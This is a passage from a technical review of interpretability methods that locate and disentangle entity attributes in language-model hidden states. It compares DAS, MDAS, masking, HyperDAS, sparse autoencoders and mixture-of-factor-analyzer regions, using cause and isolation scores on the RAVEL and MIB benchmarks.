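A method can avoid swaps during training by using only the attribute labels. Huang and colleagues tested this idea with a relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP), which comes from research on erasing concepts from hidden vectors. A linear classifier $\theta$ learns to predict the attribute from a hidden vector $h_x$. At the same time, a matrix $W$, whose rows are $k$ orthonormal directions, learns which directions to delete so that the classifier fails:

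$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{W}\,\sum_{x} \mathrm{CE}\big(\theta^\top (I - W^\top W)\,h_x,\; A_{E_x}\big)$$

Here $A_{E_x}$ is the correct attribute value for the entity in prompt $x$. The directions in $W$ are used as the feature, on the reasoning that they must contain the attribute if deleting them makes it unreadable.

This loss does not include the model's output. On new cities, RLAP's continent feature scores 89.4% on isolation but only 21.0% on cause, and some of that 21% probably comes from pairs of cities on the same continent. Yet a linear classifier can identify the continent of a new city with 96% accuracy, at least at layer 7. The country feature has the opposite problem. On new templates, it transfers the country 84.7% of the time but keeps the other attributes only 22.4% of the time. This may be because erasing the country means deleting whatever helps predict it, including much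 of the information about language and timezone.

### Masks over existing neurons

DBM, the masking method with the nearly inert award-year feature, does train on swaps. It gives each neuron $i$ a trainable number $m_i$ and computes

$$h_{\text{new}} = \big(1 - \sigma(m/T)\big) \circ h_{\text{base}} + \sigma(m/T) \circ h_{\text{source}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each number into a gate between 0 and 1, and $\circ$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A gate of 0.3 mixes 70% of the base neuron with 30% of the source neuron. Partly open gates let gradient descent adjust the mask gradually. Huang and colleagues lower the temperature $T$ from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-7}$ during training, which pushes the gates toward 0 or 1, so that by the end the swap either copies each neuron or leaves it unchanged.

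The loss is the same cross-entropy as for DAS, plus a penalty $\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$ that is meant to keep the mask small. (As written, the penalty would pull each $m_i$ toward zero, where the gate is half open. Presumably it should apply to the gates.)

A mask over Llama2-7B's hidden vector has 4,096 trainable numbers, compared with over half a million for 128 DAS directions, so it is less able to fit the peculiarities of its training pairs. It also trains somewhat faster, taking about 35 seconds per thousand pairs instead of 50. But it can only select from the existing neurons. The toy network with two neurons has four possible masks, and none of them gives the right output on all sixteen pairs, because copying one neuron transfers only part of $x_1$ and copying both also transfers $x_2$.

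The multi-task version (MDBM) adds the same isolation loss that turns DAS into MDAS. Huang and colleagues found that MDBM generally works better with no size penalty, since the isolation loss already discourages unnecessary neurons. On new cities, the isolation loss raised the isolation score of masks from 53% to 64% and lowered their cause score by one point. For DAS, it raised the isolation score by 38 points and lowered the cause score by 16. We would expect this if the attributes lie along different directions but share many of the same neurons.

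Changing coordinates helps only if the new coordinates suit the attributes. Mueller and colleagues also trained masks after rotating the hidden vector with PCA. On MIB's city task with Llama-3.1, this lowered the mean accuracy by five or six points for each of the three attributes. PCA finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, and these need not be related to countries or languages.

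### RAVEL's ranking on Llama2-7B

These are the Disentangle scores that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, in percent, averaged over the five entity types:

| Method | Supervision | New entities | New templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MDAS | cause and isolation pairs | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| DAS | cause pairs | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDBM | cause and isolation pairs | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DBM | cause pairs | 52.2 | 49.8 |
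| RLAP | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder | none for the featurizer | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Full-vector swap | none | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | none for the featurizer | 39.5 | 39.1 |

Changing nothing would score about 48%, so on new entities only the four methods that train on swaps clearly do better than that.

MDAS's lead on new entities comes mostly from cities, where it scores 73.4 against 62.1 for DAS. Over the other four entity types, it averages 56.8 against 55.1 for DAS, and it is slightly behind on verbs. Its past-tense feature keeps the other attributes 88.4% of the time but transfers the past tense of a new verb only 1.2% of the time, so the isolation loss seems to have produced a feature that does almost nothing. On new templates, MDAS is ahead on four of the five types and practically level with DAS on verbs.

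### HyperDAS

MDAS was still the best published method on RAVEL when Sun and colleagues introduced HyperDAS in 2025. Unlike MDAS, HyperDAS chooses the tokens as well as the directions.

It is a hypernetwork, meaning a network whose output sets the parameters of an operation on another network. From a description such as "the country of a city" and the target model's hidden states on both prompts, it computes a single vector that represents the target variable. It uses this vector to score every pairing of a base token with a source token, along with the option of leaving the base token alone. It also computes from it a second vector, $v$, which determines the subspace:

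$$R = R'\left(I - \frac{2\,v v^\top}{v^\top v}\right)$$

The rows of $R'$ are 128 orthonormal directions, the starting point for every attribute. The matrix in brackets, called a Householder transformation, reflects them across the plane perpendicular to $v$. Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so the new directions are also orthonormal.

The reflection does not change directions in the subspace that are perpendicular to $v$, so two subspaces made from the same $R'$ share at least 126 of their 128 dimensions. The difference between a country feature and a language feature must therefore come from the remaining one or two dimensions or from the choice of tokens.

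Sun and colleagues' ablations on cities suggest that the subspace and access to the hidden states both matter. When they removed the subspace and swapped whole vectors at the chosen tokens, HyperDAS learned to do almost nothing, scoring 0.8% on cause and 97.4% on isolation. When they instead removed its access to the hidden states while it encoded the description, isolation fell from 93.9% to 83.9% and cause fell by less than three points. So about ten points of isolation depend on adapting the feature to each pair of prompts. This makes a HyperDAS score harder to interpret than a DAS score, which describes one fixed set of directions.

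These are the scores on Llama3-8B, with cause first and isolation second:

| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS, asymmetric | HyperDAS, symmetric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | 55.8, 77.9 | 70.8, 93.9 | 76.9, 90.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0, 93.5 | 55.4, 95.1 | 59.2, 88.4 |
| Occupation | 50.7, 88.1 | 50.4, 99.1 | 47.1, 89.1 |
| Physical object | 85.0, 97.9 | 92.7, 97.2 | 94.8, 97.5 |
| Verb | 74.3, 79.6 | 93.0, 98.9 | 42.3, 82.9 |
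| Average Disentangle score | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

HyperDAS scores 84.7 overall, compared with 76.0 for MDAS. Most of the gain comes from cities and verbs; on laureates, the two methods score within a point of each other.

The 84.7 score can't be compared with the 2024 ranking because both the model and the data differ. Sun and colleagues use new prompts but mostly familiar entities, which is closer to RAVEL's test on new templates. They also leave out verb definitions and pronunciations, so a verb feature is tested for isolation against only one other attribute. MDAS scores about ten points higher in their setup than it did with Llama2-7B on new templates.

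HyperDAS needs about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS. One epoch on the country attribute takes 468,923 teraFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations) with HyperDAS and 193,833 with MDAS. HyperDAS adds 52 GB of memory to the 16 GB that Llama3-8B needs, regardless of the number of attributes, whereas MDAS adds 4.1 GB per attribute. Training thirteen or more MDAS features at once would therefore take more memory than HyperDAS, but a researcher can also train them one at a time.

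### Symmetric and asymmetric token selection

If a concept is stored at a certain token, it should be both read and overwritten there. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a symmetric variant of HyperDAS, randomly exchanging the roles of the base and source hidden states when scoring token pairs. This prevents the network from learning one rule for reading and another for writing.

Without this constraint, HyperDAS learns different rules for choosing the source and base tokens. For cities whose names have three tokens, the asymmetric variant reads from the last token of the source city's name at least 95% of the time but usually writes to the second-to-last token of the base city's name. The symmetric variant uses the last token for both.

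The asymmetric variant averages 84.7 overall and the symmetric variant 76.9, but nearly all of the difference comes from verbs. Without verbs, the averages are 81.8 and 80.5, and the symmetric variant is slightly better on cities and physical objects. For these types, it also supports a clearer claim about where the attribute is stored. A high score from the asymmetric variant shows that writing to one token has the right effects, but the model may not normally store the attribute there.

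Symmetry lowers the score more when one HyperDAS model covers all five entity types. The asymmetric version still averages 80.7, but the symmetric one drops to 54.8, close to the score for changing nothing. Its cause scores are between 2% and 22%.

The chosen tokens also depend on the layer. In the middle layers, HyperDAS mostly writes to the entity's name, as Huang and colleagues assumed. In deep layers, it sometimes writes to punctuation in JSON prompts, where nobody had previously found attributes. Either the model moves information there, or these tokens are just convenient places from which to influence the answer, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

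### Weighted swaps that reach 94%

Choosing a token is a yes-or-no decision, which gradient descent can't adjust. During training, HyperDAS therefore replaces each base token's vector with a weighted mixture before applying the subspace swap:

$$\tilde h_b = G_{b,\text{self}}\;h_b + \sum_{c} G_{b,c}\;h_c$$

Here $h_b$ is the vector of base token $b$, $h_c$ is the vector of source token $c$, and the weights $G$ come from the token scores. At test time, HyperDAS keeps a pair of tokens only if the pair's weight is the highest in both its row and its column of $G$, so each base token is matched with at most one source token, and vice versa.

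An additional sparsity loss penalizes source tokens that spread their weight over several base tokens. Sun and colleagues compared three versions of HyperDAS for occupations, with no sparsity loss, a moderate amount and too much. With weighted swaps, all three had Disentangle scores of about 94%.

Without the sparsity loss, HyperDAS copied the last token of the source entity into most of the base prompt, and its performance collapsed under one-to-one matching. When that loss was too strong, HyperDAS blended all the hidden states together and failed entirely once the selection became discrete. Even with a moderate sparsity loss, it probably performs much worse under discrete selection, since the published occupation scores in that setting average only 75%.

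The blended version is a useful warning about the isolation test, because it had a near-perfect score on both tests combined without identifying any place where the model keeps the attribute. Sun and colleagues describe interventions this flexible as closer to steering or editing the model. Discrete selection, like masking the base prompt's attribute, limits what HyperDAS can do so that its scores are better evidence about the target model.

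### Non-linear training in the 2025 shared task

The 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task on MIB produced the largest gains over DAS on the city task. MIB's training pairs include isolation pairs, so what its tables call DAS is in effect close to MDAS. Lea Hirlimann's team entered two extensions of it. One passes the features $x$ through a small network during training:

$$\hat x = \tanh\big(W_d\,\mathrm{GeLU}(W_u\,x)\big)$$

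$W_u$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices, and GeLU and tanh are standard non-linear functions. The other entry, called "orthogonal", applies only the tanh.

To judge the gains, we need to know what a swap with no knowledge of the attributes would score. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, measured this with random subspaces of the same size as the DAS features. They also tested a method of their own, PSI. These are the accuracies on Llama-3.1, with the mean over layers first and the best layer in parentheses:

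| Featurizer | Continent | Country | Language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random subspace | 62 (62) | 51 (51) | 56 (57) |
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Orthogonal | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Non-linear | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |
| PSI | 64 (77) | 54 (63) | 60 (67) |

The random scores are consistent with the earlier estimate of the score for changing nothing when some pairs share a value. At the best layer, accuracy for the country is 13 points above this level with DAS and 28 points above it with the orthogonal featurizer. The orthogonal featurizer's 79% accuracy also means that it scores at least 58% on each of the cause and isolation tests, while the corresponding minimum for DAS is 28%.

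The entries brought much smaller gains on the other tasks, or none, as with the carry. For the answer position in multiple-choice questions on Llama-3.1, the non-linear version raised the best layer's score from 91% to 94%.

The gains may have little to do with non-linear representations. Arad and colleagues, who organized the task, write that the small network is active only during training. If so, the swap still copies linear directions when MIB scores it, and the result means that good directions existed but ordinary DAS training didn't find them. The simpler orthogonal entry also does as well as the more expressive one on cities.

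Arad and colleagues call for more controls to check that such featurizers isolate concepts the model itself represents, since an expressive featurizer might learn the variable on its own. A random subspace isn't enough of a control because it isn't trained, so it can't show how much a trained featurizer could add.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing the effect of every learned swap with that of a full-vector swap at the same place. They advise against treating the learned swap's effect as evidence that the network uses that place if the full-vector swap has no effect there, even when combined with swaps elsewhere in the same layer. On RAVEL, this comparison makes sense only for cause pairs, because a full-vector swap is supposed to fail on isolation pairs. The shared-task tables don't separate the two kinds of pairs.

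Comparisons between methods also need to control for training time. Muratore and Mathis found that PSI and DAS performed about equally on multiple-choice questions with the same amount of data and training. PSI's leads over the published DAS scores on MIB therefore partly reflect longer training. The same could be true of the shared-task entries.

### Methods from 2026

PSI doesn't need labels for the expected outputs. The researcher lists the possible answers and states a rule for which prompts a swap should affect. For cities, the rule is that the output should follow the source if the base prompt asks about the target attribute, and otherwise stay the same. PSI then takes the target probabilities from the model's own answers. The method covers both tests, but it performs worse than DAS for all three attributes on both Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. Muratore and Mathis suggest this is because the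 model's probabilities over the listed answers are often too spread out to give a clear target. For the continent, the most probable answer on the list was correct on only 43.8% of prompts.

Other work in 2026 changed the coordinates before selecting among them. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the space of hidden vectors into regions, each with its own few directions of variation. Their method beat DBM on five of eight localization tasks and was often competitive with DAS. MDAS is also still in use, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses it to find a language feature for cities in Llama-3.1-8B.

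Muratore and Mathis also measured the missing baselines for indirect object identification. Changing nothing gives a squared error of 16.19 for the subject's position and 5.39 for its token. All the trained methods have much lower position errors, between 2.20 and 2.29. For the token, Mueller and colleagues had reported errors of 2.08 for DAS and 2.82 for the full-vector baseline, but Muratore and Mathis got 2.93 when they ran DAS. If that result is right, selecting directions within the attention head does not separate the token signal any better than swapping the whole head.

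## Whether features found without labels pass both tests

DAS and the other supervised methods train on the expected outputs, so an expressive one may create a variable that the model itself doesn't represent. Sparse autoencoders carry less of this risk because they learn their features before anyone has chosen a concept. There is also good reason to expect their features to pass both tests. If one feature is active for cities in Asia and another for places where people speak Japanese, copying the first should change the model's answer about a city's continent but not about its language. Researchers need labels only to decide which features to copy.

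### Swapping autoencoder features

A standard sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a hidden vector $h$ into a longer list of feature values $z$, and a decoder, which maps these values back:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + c) \qquad \hat h = Vz + d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be inactive on any one input. Training minimizes $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second encourages sparsity.

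In a swap, the encoder serves as the featurizer and the decoder as its approximate inverse. Let $F$ be the chosen features, $V_F$ the columns of $V$ that belong to them, and $e_{\text{base}} = h_{\text{base}} - \hat h_{\text{base}}$ the reconstruction error on the base input. Because the decoder is linear, the new vector is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} - e_{\text{base}} + V_F\,(z_{\text{source},F} - z_{\text{base},F})$$

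The last term is the intended change. The term $-e_{\text{base}}$ remains even if $F$ is empty, and it can turn correct answers into wrong ones. A feature that leaks nothing can therefore have a low isolation score.

Adding $e_{\text{base}}$ back after decoding removes this damage, but it also leaves in the vector whatever the autoencoder failed to capture about the base entity. If that includes the base's value for the target attribute, the cause score falls.

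### Choosing features with a classifier

Huang and colleagues trained their own autoencoders for RAVEL. Each had 16,384 features and was trained on Llama2-7B's hidden vectors from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention entities of one type. For each attribute, they trained a linear classifier on the feature values, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and kept the features whose weights exceeded a threshold. They chose PCA components in the same way. They decoded the autoencoder's features without adding back the reconstruction error, whereas PCA has no such error because it only rotates the vector.

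These are some of the results on new entities, in percent:

| Attribute | Autoencoder cause | Autoencoder isolation | PCA cause | PCA isolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continent | 15.2 | 82.5 | 45.2 | 32.7 |
| Country | 70.0 | 40.4 | 58.6 | 36.3 |
| Language | 5.0 | 91.8 | 33.3 | 34.2 |
| Timezone | 13.6 | 91.1 | 36.6 | 36.0 |
| Verb definition | 3.5 | 93.4 | 59.5 | 4.9 |
| Past tense | 87.3 | 15.4 | 95.3 | 4.6 |

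The autoencoder's features tend either to have almost no effect or to transfer almost everything. Of the 23 attributes in RAVEL, only the gender of Nobel laureates scores above 50% on both cause and isolation. Pairs of entities that already share a value may account for much of gender's cause score and all of continent's, which is 15.2%.

PCA fails for a simpler reason. The classifier mostly selected the first components, and for most attributes the largest selection scored best. Swapping these components was therefore close to swapping the full vector, which explains why PCA and the full-vector swap have nearly the same overall score.

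The classifier may partly explain the autoencoder's results. It selects features that predict the attribute, which may not be the ones the model uses. The penalty also discourages selecting two features that carry the same information. If the language is spread over ten features and three are enough to predict it, the swap copies those three and leaves the other seven at the base's value. That would produce a high isolation score and a cause score near zero, as in the language row.

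### Choosing features with a learned mask

A binary mask trained on swaps avoids this problem because it selects features by their effect on the output. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, trained such masks on four publicly available autoencoders, one from OpenAI, one from the researcher Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo Research. OpenAI's autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the most active features. Apollo's are also trained to preserve the model's output, and one is trained to preserve the hidden states in later layers as well.

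The task was to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse. GPT-2 small knows little geography, so each prompt began with five worked examples. After removing cities that the model didn't know and cities whose names have several tokens, Chaudhary and Geiger had 40 left, which gave 1,600 pairs for each target. They trained the same kind of mask on neurons as a baseline, and used DAS as an upper reference. The scores at layer 5, in percent, were:

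| Features | Country cause | Country isolation | Continent cause | Continent isolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 97 | 49 | 46 | 98 |
| OpenAI autoencoder | 88 | 53 | 48 | 91 |
| Bloom autoencoder | 79 | 48 | 45 | 79 |
| Apollo autoencoders (both) | 66 | 22 | 18 | 61 |
| DAS | 98 | 91 | 93 | 99 |

Averaged across the cause and isolation tests, neurons score 72% to 73%, OpenAI's autoencoder 70%, Bloom's 62% to 64%, and Apollo's about 40% to 44%. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that autoencoders struggle to match neurons and that none comes close to DAS, which scores 94% to 96%.

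The neuron baseline is probably weaker than it looks. The mask copied 88% of the neurons for the country, which is close to a full-vector swap, but only 12% for the continent. If slightly under half of the city pairs share a continent, copying everything would score about 100% on cause and 48% on isolation in the country task. Copying nothing would score about 48% on cause and 100% on isolation in the continent task. The scores in the table are close to these, so 72% may mean that neither the neurons nor the best autoencoder separates the two attributes at all.

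The DAS scores also need caution because the same 40 cities appear in the training and test pairs, so the directions DAS found may not work on other cities. Chaudhary and Geiger chose this easy split to give the autoencoders the best chance, which makes the autoencoders' failure more convincing but weakens the evidence for DAS.

MIB repeats the comparison on larger models. Mueller and colleagues trained masks on features from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two large public collections of autoencoders, and on neurons and PCA components. On the city task, the accuracies were as follows, with the mean over layers first and the best layer in parentheses:

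| Model and target | Neurons | Autoencoder | PCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2, continent | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 63 (70) |
| Gemma-2, country | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 47 (53) |
| Gemma-2, language | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 50 (56) |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 62 (74) |
| Llama-3.1, country | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 48 (54) |
| Llama-3.1, language | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 53 (57) |

Autoencoder features score slightly higher than neurons at the best layer for two of the Gemma-2 attributes, but their mean is lower in every row. Their mean is also lower on MIB's other tasks wherever Mueller and colleagues tested both. For the answer position in the color questions, the means on Gemma-2 are 51% for autoencoder features and 63% for neurons.

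On Llama-3.1, the autoencoder means of 64%, 50% and 55% are also within two percentage points of what Muratore and Mathis got by swapping random subspaces. So in most layers, choosing among autoencoder features worked about as well as choosing directions at random.

These features are nevertheless easier to describe than neurons. In *SAEBench*, a language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. The predictions were much more accurate for Gemma Scope's features than for neurons or PCA components. But these descriptions only cover when a feature is active. For example, a feature can be active on exactly the Asian cities even if the model relies mostly on other features to determine a city's continent.

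### How much reconstruction error explains

Chaudhary and Geiger also replaced the hidden vector with its reconstruction without copying anything. At layer 5, GPT-2 small still answered 88% to 90% of the prompts correctly with OpenAI's autoencoder and 77% to 86% with Bloom's. The two autoencoders' isolation scores for the continent were similar, at 91% and 79%, so reconstruction error alone could explain nearly all of the gap between those scores and the neurons' 98%.

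RAVEL's results for laureates suggest a similar effect. Swapping the autoencoder's feature for birth year transfers the year 0.7% of the time and has an isolation score of 80.1%. Swapping neurons selected by a mask transfers it 0.3% of the time, but the isolation score is 98.6%. Since both swaps rarely transfer the year, a likely reason for the gap in isolation is that decoding damages the vector. The damage seems to depend on the entity type. For the size of physical objects, which both swaps also rarely transfer, the isolation scores are closer, at 95.0% for the autoencoder and 98.0% for the mask.

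But reconstruction error can't explain the low cause scores for the continent. At layer 1, OpenAI's autoencoder preserves 95% of the model's answers, yet its continent feature has a cause score of only 49%, compared with 94% for DAS.

(One result at layer 1 is puzzling. With the Apollo autoencoder that also preserves later hidden states, reconstruction leaves the model with 0% to 1% of its answers, but a swap of the country feature produces the right country 86% of the time. If both measurements use the same decoder, at least one of these figures is probably wrong.)

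In MIB, Mueller and colleagues add the base input's reconstruction error back after every swap. An empty mask then leaves the hidden vector unchanged, so reconstruction error can't lower the autoencoder's score. Even with this correction, the autoencoder's features did no better than neurons.

Adding the error back may have lowered the autoencoder features' score for answer position. At the best layer on Gemma-2, the full-vector swap scores 77% and the autoencoder features 65%. Even a mask that selects every autoencoder feature leaves the base's error in place, so it can't reproduce the full-vector swap the way a mask that selects every neuron can. If the error contains some of the information about position, no choice of features can transfer all of that information.

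*SAEBench* compares results with and without the error added back. Adding it lowered the cause score, and often lowered the average of cause and isolation by about two points, so Karvonen, Rager and their colleagues left it out of their RAVEL test. On their autoencoders, the base information in the error apparently did more harm than the decoding damage.

### Larger autoencoders and different designs

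RAVEL's autoencoders were small by current standards and trained on a narrow set of sentences, and GPT-2 small is a weak model. Neither objection applies to MIB, which uses large autoencoders trained on general text. But MIB covers only one collection of autoencoders per model, and other designs could do better.

*SAEBench* tests this with more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. Each autoencoder has about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, of which between 20 and 1,000 are active on a typical token. The RAVEL part of the benchmark covers three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of laureates (country of birth, field and gender). A mask is trained on 7,000 pairs, half cause and half isolation, and tested on another 3,000. The upper reference, a set of directions and a mask trained together on both kinds of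 pairs, reaches 87%. It was trained for ten passes through the data instead of two because it has more parameters to learn.

Every newer autoencoder design beat the standard ReLU design on the RAVEL test. Matryoshka autoencoders, whose nested sets of features capture both broad and narrow concepts, did best in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features. They reconstruct hidden vectors slightly less accurately than some other designs, so their advantage can't come from smaller reconstruction error.

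A likely explanation is feature absorption, which *SAEBench* illustrates with India and Asia. If an autoencoder had a feature for each, both would be active on an Indian city. But being in India implies being in Asia, so the sparsity penalty favors an autoencoder in which the Asia feature stays off for Indian cities.

Absorption would hurt results on both tests. Copying the Asia feature from Mumbai to Paris would copy a zero, so the continent wouldn't change. Copying the India feature would transfer the continent, but also the country. If this happens often, the sparsity meant to separate concepts ties the continent to the country. Absorption would also explain why the Matryoshka design helps, since its broad features have to reconstruct the vector without the narrow ones.

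As the number of features grew, absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Most designs also did worse on a different test of separation, which measures whether one concept can be removed from a classifier without removing another.

Having more active features did help on the RAVEL test, where scores were highest with over 400 active features per token. The best setting for isolation is therefore well above the range of 20 to 200 that researchers usually choose to make features interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse autoencoder has to combine several concepts in each active feature. Denser autoencoders also reconstruct the vector better, which matters because the test leaves out the reconstruction error.

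### Regions instead of directions

An autoencoder describes every hidden vector with the same set of directions. Shafran and colleagues, who instead give each region of the space its own directions, find the regions with an older statistical method, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). Region $k$ has a center $\mu_k$ and a matrix $L_k$ whose columns are its local directions. The method approximates a hidden vector as

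$$h \approx \sum_k R_k(h)\,\big(\mu_k + L_k\,y_k(h)\big)$$

where $R_k(h)$ is the probability that $h$ belongs to region $k$, and $y_k(h)$ gives its position within that region. Training needs no concept labels, because it only adjusts the regions to make the observed hidden vectors as probable as possible. The probabilities $R_k$ depend on $h$ non-linearly, so a region can represent a concept that has no single direction of its own.

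For MIB, Shafran and colleagues trained a mask over the region weights and local coordinates. These are the accuracies they report at the best layer:

| Model and target | PCA | Autoencoder | MFA | Neurons (DBM) | DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
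| Gemma-2, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beats the autoencoder in all eight rows and PCA in seven. The exception is the answer position on Llama-3.1, where PCA is almost four points ahead, so the paper's claim that MFA consistently improves on unsupervised baselines is slightly too strong.

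MFA beats the mask over neurons in five rows and DAS in two, both for the continent. Its lead over DAS on Llama-3.1 is only half a point and depends on which baseline figure is right. Shafran and colleagues took their baselines from MIB, but Mueller and colleagues' own table gives DAS 83% in that row, which would put it ahead of MFA. On Gemma-2, MFA leads with either figure. For language and country, MFA trails DAS by one to two points on Llama-3.1 and by six to eight on Gemma-2. The best entries to the 2025 shared task are further ahead, leading MFA on Llama-3.1 by about 7 points for the continent, 12 for the language and 16 for the country.

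The 85.7% score for the continent on Gemma-2 is the strongest result on these tests for features found without labels, so the cause and isolation scores are both at least 71%. It also answers the objection that the masks are at fault, at least for this attribute, because the same kind of mask scores 14 points higher on MFA's coordinates than on the autoencoder's.

When Shafran and colleagues restricted the mask to the region centers on Gemma-2, accuracy hardly changed for the continent (86%), language (64%) or country (59%), but it fell from 80% to 39% for the answer position. City attributes therefore seem to depend on which region a vector is in, while the answer position depends on where the vector lies within its region.

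But the comparison with autoencoders isn't entirely fair, because Shafran and colleagues trained MFA on hidden vectors from MIB's own training prompts, while the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope autoencoders learned from general text. Regions fitted to city prompts may follow continents only because the prompts differ in little else. Shafran and colleagues also trained large MFAs on general text, but used them to study and steer the models, not to get the MIB scores. Testing those MFAs on MIB, or training an autoencoder on MIB's training prompts, would show how much of the gain comes from the regions and how much from the training data.

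## Attributes that resist separation, and how to read a failed isolation test

Even the best supervised features fail some isolation tests. A low isolation score has at least four possible explanations:

1. A clean feature exists, but the method missed it.
2. The model stores the attributes together, so no feature holds one without the other.
3. One attribute follows from another, and a later layer works it out. A city's country determines its continent, so a consistent model that now places Paris in Japan should also place it in Asia.
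4. The researcher swapped at the wrong layer or token.

An isolation test can fail because the model stores two attributes jointly or because the method missed a feature. Only the first would teach us something about the model. Huang and colleagues describe evidence that two attributes can't be separated as an insight into how the model organizes its knowledge. We need further experiments to distinguish the two cases, because the score alone isn't enough.

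### City attributes that stay linked

Huang and colleagues drew heat maps for cities showing how often each of the six attributes takes the source's value when a given feature is swapped. They compared five supervised methods, which were RLAP, DBM, DAS, and the multi-task versions of DBM and DAS. Under all five, swapping a feature for country also tends to change language, and vice versa. The same is true of latitude and longitude. Language and continent, however, can be separated.

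Correlations between the attributes don't explain this pattern. A city's language is a good predictor of its continent, but the two can be separated, while latitude and longitude stay linked even though one is a poor predictor of the other. The model may encode a city's location as a whole, or the link may come from the prompts, which ask for both numbers in nearly the same format.

In every method's heat map, most features also change the continent. But two random cities often share a continent, so a continent entry of 0.2 means very little.

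The links are weaker under MDAS, and the isolation scores limit how strong they can be. On new cities, the MDAS longitude feature has an isolation score of 93.1%, about 7 points below 100%. The model's own errors account for about 3 of those points. The score is an average over five attributes, so even if latitude accounted for all of the remaining 4 points, the swap would spoil it at most about 20% of the time. By the same calculation, swapping the country feature could spoil the language up to about 70% of the time. The scores therefore rule out a strong link between longitude and latitude, but not between country and language.

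### Searching harder for a clean feature

Five methods agree, so one training objective is unlikely to be the cause. But all five copy a linear part of the same vector, at the last token of the city's name, so they could all miss the same thing.

One way to check a failed isolation test is to run a better search at the same layer and token. If that search finds a feature that passes both the cause and isolation tests, the earlier failure came from the search method, but such a feature may exist even if the search finds nothing. In MIB, the best entries to the 2025 shared task found directions for the country variable that ordinary DAS training had missed.

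Researchers could also measure how often a method misses a feature known to exist. Mueller and colleagues did something similar for circuits when they trained a six-layer transformer to implement a known circuit, then checked which of its connections each method found. Researchers could test DAS and MDAS the same way on a model trained to store two attributes separately.

Before explaining why country is harder to separate, though, it is worth checking that it is. Mueller and colleagues write that all five of their methods score lower on country than on continent or language, but their table has exceptions. For example, the full-vector swap on Gemma-2 averages 49% for country and 45% for language. The baselines also differ by attribute. Muratore and Mathis found that random subspaces on Gemma-2 score 62% for continent, 51% for country and 55% for language at the best layer. DAS beats these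 baselines by 23, 16 and 15 points, so by this measure country is no harder than language.

### Joint storage or a later inference

Suppose a swap of the country feature also changes the language. The feature may contain the language, or a later layer may infer the language from the new country. A source city whose language is unusual for its country can tell these apart. Take "People in Tokyo speak" as the base prompt and Montreal as the source, and assume the model knows that people in Montreal mainly speak French:

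| What the country feature does | Output |
| --- | --- |
| Carries the country only, and the model looks up the language separately | Japanese |
| Carries the language along with the country | French |
| Carries the country only, and a later layer infers the language from it | English |

RAVEL's isolation score counts both "French" and "English" as failures, although they point to different explanations.

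A few such cities may be enough in theory, but in practice it takes more. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that a couple of examples where the concepts differ are theoretically sufficient. In their experiments with artificially correlated concepts, linear classifiers performed consistently up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then got worse.

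The same experiments show why attributes that can be read separately may still be linked. Most sparse autoencoder features predicted only one of four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and domain), but steering the best feature for a concept often changed the others. With standard autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, the effect on the intended concept was about a quarter of the combined effect on the other three. Some of this spillover may come from the strength of the steering, which set each feature to five times its highest normal value.

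Nearly every country lies in one continent, so hardly any source inputs share the base input's country but differ in continent. The direction of the effect can help explain a failed isolation test here. If a later layer infers the continent from the country, swapping the country changes the continent, but swapping the continent doesn't change the country. If the model stores them together, each swap changes both.

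In a stricter test, the researcher swaps the country at one layer and resets the continent feature to its base value at a later layer. If the model gives the source's country and the base's continent, the two attributes are separate by the later layer, and the link came from a computation between the two layers.

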